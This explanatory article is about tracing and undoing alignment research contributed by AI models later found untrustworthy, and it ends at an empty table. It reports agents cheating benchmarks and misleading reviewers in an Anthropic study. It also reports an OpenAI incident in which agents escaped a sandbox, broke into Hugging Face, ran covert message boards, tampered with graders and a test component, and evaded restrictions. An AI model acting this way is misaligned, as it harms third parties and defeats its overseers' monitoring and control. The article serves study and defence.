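# Undoing AI-produced alignment work after the AI that produced it is found untrustworthy

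## What does a distrusted AI researcher leave behind?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of this work involves writing tests designed to elicit lying or flattery from a model, training the model to stop, and checking whether the improvement holds in situations the tests did not cover. AI systems now take part in every step. They write code, produce training data, build and grade tests, propose training methods, and sometimes run a whole project from hypothesis to write-up.

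A developer who later finds one of these systems untrustworthy can stop using it the same day, but other people and models may already have been using its work for months. A *distrusted model* is an AI system whose work others relied on and whose reliability or intentions are now in doubt. A *contribution* is anything it produced that others used. A *successor model* is a later model that developers built using an earlier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), data, code or methods. Anything that depends on a distrusted source carries *taint*, which is a reason to doubt it but doesn't prove it wrong. Much tainted work may be sound, but it is hard to tell which.

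### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed accounts of AI systems doing this work. In April 2026 it published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the results as a share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, though humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

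A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August 2026. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures of language models. These were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of pursuing the goal), prompt injection, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation and concealing uncertainty.

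Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey compiled by four "librarian" agents. An agent would pick a method, write a short paper describing it, and submit the training code to a monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model of two to seven billion parameters for about half an hour on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model. The result and the code then went to a shared forum, where the other four agents could copy and extend the code.

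The score measures how far a method moves a model from its starting performance toward a perfect result. If the untrained model scores *b* on a benchmark (a standard test) and the trained model scores *s*, with 1 as the maximum, the method has closed (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the gap. Improving from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half of it. Chen and colleagues combined these fractions across three to five benchmarks per failure with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark at its starting value scored zero overall.

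The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, supplied 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after a first result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

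Anthropic barred the agents from training the target model on their own outputs or those of any other frontier model, from using benchmark data in any form, and from using a larger model to generate data. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly lowered the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. The ban on the agents' own outputs matters most to anyone who later has to undo the work, because it closes the most direct route by which a model could pass its dispositions to another. But enforcement is a weak point, because the monitor that read the code was also Claude Opus 4.8, as was the reviewer that later confirmed suspected cases of cheating. A serious finding against Opus 4.8 would therefore discredit both the research and a large part of the checking.

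### How the work reaches later models

Small open models are very different from the products people use, and for those products the evidence begins with code. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code, the company's coding tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. By September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure volume without showing how much of the safety-critical code Claude wrote.

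In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on how it tested the model, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools used to measure it. It judged the risk insignificant in this case, partly because its training practices seemed unlikely to produce dangerous goals and partly because it had found no evidence of such goals. That lack of evidence is weaker support than it would otherwise be, because the model had helped to repair the tools used to look for it.

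Training data produced by an AI can also shape later models. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the ten failures in an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full alignment training of the released Opus 4.8. The experiment was run on a side branch, not on the released model. But Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude surpasses the best human researchers.

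Contributions enter later work in different ways, which makes some harder to remove than others. *Code* enters when an engineer merges it, and it remains a readable, dated file. Its effects can outlast it, though. Repairing a faulty filter, for example, does not fix a model already trained on the bad examples it let through. *Data* enters through training. Each example slightly shifts many weights, and afterwards no single part of the model corresponds to that example. One AI system's judgements of another's answers also count as data when developers use them as a training signal, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6 with reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

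A bad *evaluation* determines which of 150 candidate methods wins and which model a company releases, even though it may put nothing into a model directly. Another team can apply a *method* to a different model without copying a single line or example from the original, and Anthropic has released its research harness so that outsiders can align their own models with it. *Conclusions*, such as the claim that a certain training method reduces deception, become premises in other papers, in release decisions and in *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

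*Ideas* are the hardest to trace, since a person or an agent can take one up without leaving a record. Even in the August study, it is not obvious which part of the agents' methods against sycophancy to credit to Claude, because 98% of them built on one published technique. The agents also used each other's results. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although each condition had only one run.

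Tracing what the AI left behind requires *provenance*, the record of who or what produced an item, from which inputs and by which steps. With enough provenance, an investigator can draw a *dependency graph*, which has an arrow from each item to everything that people or systems built from it.

### Three grounds for distrust

Where to look for damage depends on why the developer stopped trusting the model. Deliberate sabotage is the worst case. Joe Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research describes power-seeking AI systems that strategically corrupt their research or withhold their best work. Withheld work leaves no faulty item to find, and corrupted work is hard to find by random sampling because a saboteur chooses where to do harm. A random sample of a thousand sound contributions gives little assurance about one altered line in the test for a successor model. Investigators therefore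 have to start from motive and opportunity, and read most closely whatever could have helped the model escape monitoring or shape the next model.

In careless or reward-seeking work, by contrast, the faults cluster where a score was at stake and the honest route was hard. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. In the August study, the monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents (26) had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten had built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight had tried to mislead the reviewer, with some overlap. None of the cheating attempts became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. Faults of this kind recur in recognisable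 forms, so sampling works, and transcripts help as long as the model writes down what it is doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because the models did write this down, but warns that future models may not.

A distrusted AI researcher can also leave behind honest but systematic errors. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that a model that is not scheming can still make mistakes that its human reviewers would struggle to notice. Their example is an agent that names a file *scheming_test.py*, which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. Searching the transcripts for bad intentions would find nothing. After finding one such mistake, it is more useful to check every place where the model made the same kind of decision. A second model's opinion adds less if the two models share weights, training data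 or training methods.

The grounds can be hard to tell apart in practice. One agent in the August study planned to imitate a forbidden benchmark and noted that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". It was probably trying to get a better score, but a saboteur would also mislead the reviewer, so an investigator who cannot settle the motive has to make the wider search. Whichever of the three grounds applies, the discovery is what philosophers call an *undercutting defeater*, meaning that it removes the support for a claim without showing the claim to be false.

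### Withdrawing trust after the fact

Developers can withdraw a model, as OpenAI has already done with an internal one, but they have to undo its effects separately. After a distrusted model is switched off, its merged code keeps running. A successor trained on its data is still shaped by that data, even if someone later deletes it. A release decision based on a bad test also stands until someone reopens it.

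When developers hand alignment research to AI in stages, this job grows with every stage. Bowkis and colleagues describe the usual plan, in which humans establish that Agent 0 is not scheming, Agent 0 helps produce the evidence that Agent 1 is not, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on, up to systems far more capable than people. If investigators later discredit Agent 1, the case for Agent 2 loses support, and so does whatever Agent 2 helped establish about Agent 3. The later agents might all be harmless, but the developer would no longer have good grounds for thinking so.

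Such plans rely on people being able to change their minds. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes deference as having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. It allows for deferring on some tasks well before others, and says the systems should preserve humanity's options and stay *corrigible* (open to correction by some human group). Carlsmith considers an arrangement in which automated research runs ahead while humans evaluate the results and step in only when they see a problem. Stepping in helps only if they can also deal with what the AI has already done on the task. *Revocability* is how far people can take back a grant of trust together with its effects, and it decreases as people defer more to AI. Redwood Research defines full deference as the condition in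 which humans would be in trouble if the AI turned out to be egregiously misaligned.

Four remedies are available, and they differ a great deal in cost.

- To *remove* a contribution is to take it out of the place where it sits and keep the rest. For a file this means deletion. For data that a model has trained on it means *unlearning*, changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data.
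- To *roll back* is to return to a version from before the contribution entered and rebuild from there. In the Sonnet 5 experiment, Anthropic would go back to the early checkpoint and train it again on other data, losing any good work done since.
- To *re-derive* a result is to reach it again with people or systems that did not use the distrusted work. A fresh copy of the same model does not qualify. Nor is it certain that humans would get there quickly: on three of the seven failures they attempted, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas.
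- To *recheck* is to leave the contribution in place and test it again, with tools that owe nothing to the distrusted model. Retraining the ten winning methods from August on their original small models would take about five hours on one processor. Confirming that the benchmarks and the scoring code are sound would take people much longer.

Some results can be checked without trusting the model that produced them. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a reader can check a textbook's claims, or can ask whether its writers are competent and honest. Distrust of a model removes only the second kind of assurance. A formal proof that a simple program can verify step by step is just as valid if a saboteur wrote it, provided that the program is trustworthy and somebody has confirmed that the theorem states what its users need.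 An informal proof offers less protection because models already produce convincing false ones, as Bowkis and colleagues note. Much of alignment research does not consist of provable claims. Whether good benchmark scores mean that a model will behave well in deployment is a matter of judgement, and if a distrusted model made that judgement, someone else has to make it again.

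## Has an AI developer already had to withdraw a model and what was built from it?

The nearest case is OpenAI's response to an intrusion in July 2026. During an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit security flaws, AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, largely in an attempt to cheat on the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did the rest.

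OpenAI then shut down the research model and the models derived from it because of what the agents had done during a test. Nobody had raised doubts about the model's research. A small number of staff had used the model for internal research, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes no review of that research or of anything built on it. The case is therefore good evidence of how a developer shuts down a family of models, but much weaker evidence of how it would undo their work.

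### The shutdown

OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on July 20. That day it blocked the test from running and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down every workload involving the research model's family, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) for the research model and what it calls "derivative models". On July 29 it shut down a little-used checkpoint from the same family that it had identified only after the first sweep. It moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

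The late discovery suggests that OpenAI either had no complete list of the family's checkpoints or had not compared its list with what was running. OpenAI does not say how it found the last one. A checkpoint should be among the easiest things to trace, because it is a large file on the company's own machines with a known parent. If staff can overlook one for six days during a company-wide emergency response, they could go much longer without noticing a dataset or filtering script that the model wrote months earlier.

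OpenAI also does not define "derivative" or say how many there are. The term might cover only models that started from the research model's weights, or it might include models trained to imitate the research model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI evidently knows that bad behaviour can spread through distillation, since it plans to test internal models that serve "as teachers for distillation" and to filter AI-generated training data more strictly. A developer that stops a derivative must still decide whether to delete it, retrain it from an earlier point, or clear it and resume using it. OpenAI says only that it allows models back one workload at a time, under restrictions.

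The response also delayed other work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new, more secure environments first. Until those workloads had moved, the pause also delayed some of the research OpenAI needed to fix its models. The incident was not the only reason for these delays, because OpenAI was also responding to signs that Astra, its next major model, might be capable of dangerous cyberattacks.

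### What the clean-up left behind

Two episodes from July show why a developer has to deal with both a model and what it leaves behind. Since May, agents in training had been using a shared software store as an unofficial message board. Their activity crashed the store on July 4, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. By July 8, agents running on the research model had set up a new board by a different method. OpenAI had trained that model while the first board was in use, and it thinks that rewards for similar behaviour probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea. Rebuilding the store did not change the model's weights, so any such tendency remained.

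On July 19, a different internal model from the same family as Astra found material that the earlier agents had left in the store. Its agents used this material to regain the administrator access that the earlier agents had held, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. They needed nothing from the research model's weights, so locking those weights earlier would not have stopped them.

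In another episode, an agent replaced a trusted component of a security test with its own version, which later tests might have run. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and searched for workloads that had used the altered component, but found no evidence of any. This is the clearest example in the case of tracing a corrupted item to its possible users. Other systems would have had to request the component by name, which is not true of an idea or a research conclusion.

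The test results are also suspect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents got the correct answer by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had found it. A high score from those runs would be weak evidence of a model's ability. OpenAI disabled the test but does not describe correcting any scores or reopening decisions that relied on them.

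### The review of past transcripts

OpenAI used automated monitors to review millions of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, including the models' written reasoning. It had adjusted the monitors after the intrusion to catch the kinds of behaviour that led to it. These monitors had not been running on the July evaluations, so the review was possible only because OpenAI had kept the records.

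The review found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour that later caused the trouble. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made the model more likely to do the same again. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no option for setting one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this sort of tampering with surrounding systems became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

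Impossible tasks seem to have made things worse. The security test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the board.

Some agents had tried to deceive the automated graders by altering their own outputs or message logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its graders and monitors used, and that it saw little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. The review relied on those same records, so it would have been much less reliable if they had been changed. The models also described these attempts very explicitly in their written reasoning, which fits careless or reward-seeking work better than deliberate sabotage.

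OpenAI traced the research model's behavior back to the training that had shaped it. Undoing the model's work would mean following the dependencies forward, to whatever people and other models had taken from it. The two searches can share records, but a training transcript won't show who later used the model's code.

The backward search helps a developer decide which other models to distrust. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally learned to improvise communication channels during the training of several models, including the one behind the intrusion. Two models can develop the same fault from the same badly designed tasks even if neither was built from the other, so shutting down only one model and those built from it may be too narrow a response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment",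 as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI allowed a small outside team to examine the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra came from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, nearly all from July 7 to 13.

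The agreement limited the investigators to studying how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the Hugging Face attack. According to Greenblatt's summary, the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or the effectiveness of OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. The team took no payment from OpenAI and did not see the company's report before it came out. Their work supports OpenAI's account of the agents' motives, but it does not establish whether OpenAI found every derivative model or searched its old transcripts well.

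The team also could not query the research model. According to passages that readers quote in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told the team that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevents experiments that might show what else the model would have done. OpenAI could still allow such experiments, because it kept the weights. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted more, calling for companies to investigate what "motives" drove the most serious incidents and how training produced them.

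The team had many transcripts to read and little time, so it relied heavily on AI to analyse them. It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a minor part in the intrusion. A footnote quoted by LessWrong readers describes one error in this analysis. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description. The AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, so its account was substantially misleading. The team had a second AI check the episode, and the second AI suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

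The investigators had no specific evidence that either AI was downplaying the deception on purpose, but the second check did not correct the first. People could hardly have read everything themselves, since the team estimated that analyzing roughly one week of activity used about $400,000 worth of AI processing at public prices. An investigation into months of research by a distrusted model would face the same problem on a larger scale.

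### Two partial withdrawals

OpenAI also shelved the planned release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI kept the base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to behave in particular ways, for further training. This rollback saves the most expensive part of the work, and it makes sense if the fault entered during the later training. If the fault came from AI-generated text in the base model's training data, new behavioural training would start from the same problem.

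The other case is a model that OpenAI built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI credits it with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of a given size on a plane. OpenAI has not identified it as the model behind the July intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access after the model repeatedly worked around restrictions. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that could interrupt a session.

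OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. The evidence for restoring trust was fairly thin, because replays don't reproduce the original conditions exactly and a few known failures can't represent all the unknown ones.

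OpenAI did not withdraw the mathematics after the pause. In its account of the episode, it still credits the model with the disproof, which mathematicians can check themselves.

Another of the model's contributions had already spread beyond OpenAI's control. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It devised a better way of reducing the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each training step. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to an internal channel, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission, and the model got past its restrictions to make one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already read it. OpenAI lists six successive record entries that cite it, which brought the number of steps down from 3,030 to 2,890. Anthropic's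 Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the six while another company was evaluating it. The method appears to be sound, and anyone can test it by running the code, so nobody has much reason to remove it. OpenAI tracked its spread through citations, so the list would not include anyone who used the method without citing it.

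## How can one find out what a distrusted AI contributed?

OpenAI could follow its model's learning-rate method from one contest entry to the next because the contestants cited it. Inside a company, people rarely cite a script or a batch of training examples, so an investigator depends on record-keeping that somebody set up beforehand. The usual vocabulary for these records comes from *PROV-DM*, a standard from the web standards consortium W3C. It has three basic terms: *entities* (items such as files, datasets or model weights), *activities* (processes such as a training run) and *agents* (the people, organisations or programs responsible).

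Suppose a model writes a filtering script, and an engineer runs it over transcripts to make a dataset. The script, the transcripts and the dataset are entities. The filtering is an activity that used the script and the transcripts and generated the dataset. The engineer is the agent responsible for the filtering, and the model is the agent responsible for the script. If the record names only the engineer, the dataset looks like human work, and a later search for the model's contributions will miss it.

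PROV links each product back to its sources, so finding a distrusted model's contributions means following those links in reverse. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to support this search for AI agents. Its system saves each call to a model, with the prompt, the response and the model's name and settings, and links the call to the ordinary steps of the work. A user can then look up which later outputs a particular agent step affected.

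They tried it on a metal 3D-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model helps choose the settings for each layer. Each choice informs the next, so an early mistake can affect the whole print. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. For alignment work, identity has to mean the exact model version, since a developer may distrust one version and still rely on the next.

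### Code changes

Code is the easiest level to trace. Git, the program most developers use to manage code, stores every change with its date and the name of whoever committed it. The commit message can also name an AI. Claude Code adds a "Co-Authored-By" line by default, and the Linux kernel project asks contributors for an "Assisted-by" line that includes the model version. But anyone can delete or leave out these lines, so a missing label doesn't prove that a human wrote the code. A label that says only "Claude" would also help little at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the merged code. An investigator would want the model version, a link to the session where the model wrote the change, and the name of the reviewer, particularly if the reviewer was also an AI.

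Commit history covers source code, but the programs that run are built from that code in several steps. Signed build records cover those steps. With in-toto, an open framework for securing software production, a project's owner lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a statement with the *hashes* (short fingerprints that change if a file is altered) of the files that went in and came out. A checker can then confirm that the files leaving one step are the same ones that entered the next.

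A related standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), grades how far to trust such records. At level 1 a record exists, at level 2 the build service signs it, and at level 3 the service keeps its signing key away from the build steps. Level 3 matters if an agent writes the build scripts, because those scripts could otherwise forge the record. With good build records, an investigator can list every running service that contains a bad commit. The signatures don't show whether a commit is bad, because sabotaged code that went through the approved steps will also have valid signatures.

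If nobody labelled the changes, investigators can still compare the code with saved agent sessions by matching text and timestamps. Without saved sessions, they can only guess from style which changes the AI made. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, advise against relying on this kind of detection because each improvement in detection also helps people who want to evade it.

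### Datasets

*Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) recommends a minimum record of AI use in research: the model and its version, its settings, the prompts, the outputs and any human edits. A developer should keep the same record for every batch of AI-written examples. Saving only the prompts isn't enough, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next time. For training data, the record should also cover the filters and AI judges that decided which examples to keep, since a distrusted judge can shape a dataset even when humans wrote every word of it.

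Years after a model is trained, someone may want to know whether a particular dataset went into it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that, for a single text, checking whether a large language model predicts it suspiciously well is often little better than guessing. The model may predict the text well because it trained on it or just because the text is ordinary.

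*Data-use auditing* uses random choice to get around the problem. In the method that Huang, Gong and Reiter described in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (2024), the data's owner makes two slightly different versions of each item, releases one at random and keeps the other secret. A model that never trained on the released data should fit the released version better than the secret one in about half the pairs. With 100 pairs, a better fit to the released version in 65 or more would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Because the test combines many items, it works even if the evidence from each one is weak.

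A developer could adapt this with little effort by having its model write two answers to each of a few hundred prompts and putting one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training set. The developer has to make the random choice before training. If it picked the better answer each time instead, the model under test might prefer the chosen answers only because they are better.

Another method is to look for a watermark, a slight statistical bias in a model's choice of words that a detector can recognise. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues reported in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model fine-tuned on another model's watermarked text picks up traces of the bias. They could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. This method would reveal that a successor had trained on the distrusted model's outputs even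 if nobody had recorded it, provided those outputs were watermarked.

### Training runs

A training run combines many inputs, so its record should list the starting checkpoint, the datasets, the code version, the settings, the random seeds, any model that supplied rewards, and every checkpoint the run produced. The record should identify files by hash, because people rename and copy them. OpenAI may not have had such a list when it overlooked a checkpoint in July.

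If the record is missing, a model's weights still contain evidence of its ancestry. Training begins from random numbers, and further training usually changes a finished model's weights only a little. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether two models are related. The internal units of a neural network have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If two models started from independent random weights, one should resemble the other no more closely than it resembles a shuffled copy of the other. If the unshuffled match is much closer, the two share an ancestor. The test correctly identified every related pair among all 210 pairings of 21 open models.

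The test cannot detect whether one model learned from another's outputs, because a model trained from scratch on another's answers shares none of its weights. Investigators can instead check whether a suspected descendant's outputs agree with the distrusted model's more often than unrelated models' outputs do. This is weaker evidence, because two models may also agree if they were trained on the same web pages. Neither comparison would show that a developer had used a training method the distrusted model devised, because the method may leave no distinctive trace.

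Published research systems rarely come with this much information. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. These figures cover only published material, and a company may keep much more internally.

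### Claims

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that PROV records and agent logs show what a system ran but not why a claim holds. In one case they describe, The AI Scientist, an automated research system, tried to reduce the computation needed for training without losing accuracy. Its method increased both accuracy and computation, but the write-up presented this as improved efficiency. Someone could trace every number in the write-up to a real run and still be misled by its conclusion.

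The remedy is to link each claim, when it is written, to the specific evidence for and against it. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring how many claims have such links, whether the evidence supports the claims, whether conflicts are visible, and how much effort a check takes. Zhou and Yu have tried something similar on research in their own laboratory. Their index links each claim to a source identified by its hash or by a dated reference, and a program marks sentences that should have an entry. They had no control group and don't claim that the method improved the research.

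In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish links that show what influenced a result from links that show what supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause a decision without supporting it. After a developer stops trusting a model, an investigator needs the influence links to know where to look and the support links to see which conclusions may no longer be justified.

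### How well do auditors find errors in research records?

In practice, other AIs will do much of the searching through these records. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent*, using a research system that saves every step in a tree of checkpoints. They took 50 claims from one of its projects, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They scored the auditor with F1, which combines the share of its accusations that were right with the share of altered claims it caught, and has a maximum of 1.

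The best auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor with only the report must have missed most of the alterations or wrongly flagged a great many claims.

The organisation of the records mattered as well as their completeness. The same kind of auditor did worse on the records of two other research systems, even though those records usually contained the evidence. In one project, the altered report omitted a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

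Queen and colleagues then gave eight people one hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted in a paper. The four who had an audit agent and the full record found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, while the four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. The second group lacked both the record and an AI to search it, so it is impossible to tell which made the difference.

The same system also had a real fault. An audit agent noticed that the system was using saved predictions, and traced them to a download of test data that the system was supposed to avoid. Because the provenance record identified the round of the download, the researchers could return to the checkpoint at the end of round 5, block the download and rerun the work from there. Without the round number, they would have had to guess how far back to go or discard the whole project.

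Deliberate sabotage was much harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert stood in for a misaligned AI. The expert carried out ten new AI safety projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to reach a wrong conclusion. Each of the 25 human auditors had 90 minutes per project, with logs of the work, AI assistance and the ability to rerun experiments.

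In comparisons between one audit of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion rating 59% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Auditors fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of their chances. Claude Fable 5.1, the best AI auditor at naming flaws, reached 73% on the comparisons and fully identified flaws 32% of the time, without running any experiments. Even when Shenoy and colleagues pooled every human and AI report, 13 of the 33 planted flaws had not been fully diagnosed.

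The auditors also knew that half the projects were sabotaged. If only one project in a hundred were sabotaged and the auditors performed equally well, about 1.6% of the projects they flagged would actually be sabotaged. The results come from a single saboteur, who had the advantage of knowing the honest answer before starting.

The two studies tested different kinds of tampering, which helps explain the gap between their results. Queen and colleagues altered claims so that they contradicted a truthful record, and an auditor could catch them by checking that record. In the sabotage study, the record could accurately describe research that somebody had sabotaged, so an auditor might find no contradiction. Good provenance makes it hard to lie about what was done, but it protects much less against work done badly on purpose.

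### Seven of nine

A hypothetical example shows what an investigator can do with well-kept records. Suppose a developer stops trusting Model A, which made dataset D1, training method M1, evaluation E1 and monitoring code F1. Humans made dataset D2 and evaluation E2. The developer used D1, D2 and M1 to train Model B, and then trained Model C on B's outputs. Safety case S cites E1, E2 and F1 to argue that B is safe enough for a limited use.

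The arrows from A lead directly to D1, M1, E1 and F1. D1 and M1 lead to B, which leads to C, while E1 and F1 lead to S. Seven of the nine items are therefore tainted, all except D2 and E2. The developer now knows where to look but not how badly S is affected, because the arrow from E1 to S means only that S cites E1, and S may not depend on it.

Computer scientists worked on this problem decades ago, for programs whose assumptions might later turn out to be wrong. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Jon Doyle, 1979) describes a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. A belief is "in" if at least one of its reasons is valid and "out" if none is. A belief goes out when an undercutting defeater removes its last valid reason, but the belief may still be true.

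To apply this to the example, the developer enters two assumptions, T (A's work is reliable) and H (the humans' work is reliable). The developer also enters three separate reasons for S: B passed E1, B passed E2, and F1 would catch B misbehaving. The program then works out what changes when A is no longer trusted.

1. The developer marks T as out.
2. The program looks up every belief that has T among its reasons. It finds that D1, M1, E1 and F1 are supposed to be sound only because A made them, so it marks those four beliefs as out.
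3. It looks up whatever relied on those four. The belief that B had sound training goes out, because it needed D1 and M1 as well as D2. The belief that C had sound training then goes out too.
4. It reaches S. The reasons that go through E1 and F1 have failed, but the reason that goes through E2 depends only on H and is still valid. S stays in.

Whether a belief survives the loss of an assumption depends on how the reasons for the belief combine. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a truth maintenance system that stores, for each belief, the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to establish it. Withdrawing an assumption deletes every set that contains it, and a belief survives if any of its sets is left.

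| What S needs | Sets of assumptions behind S | After T is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
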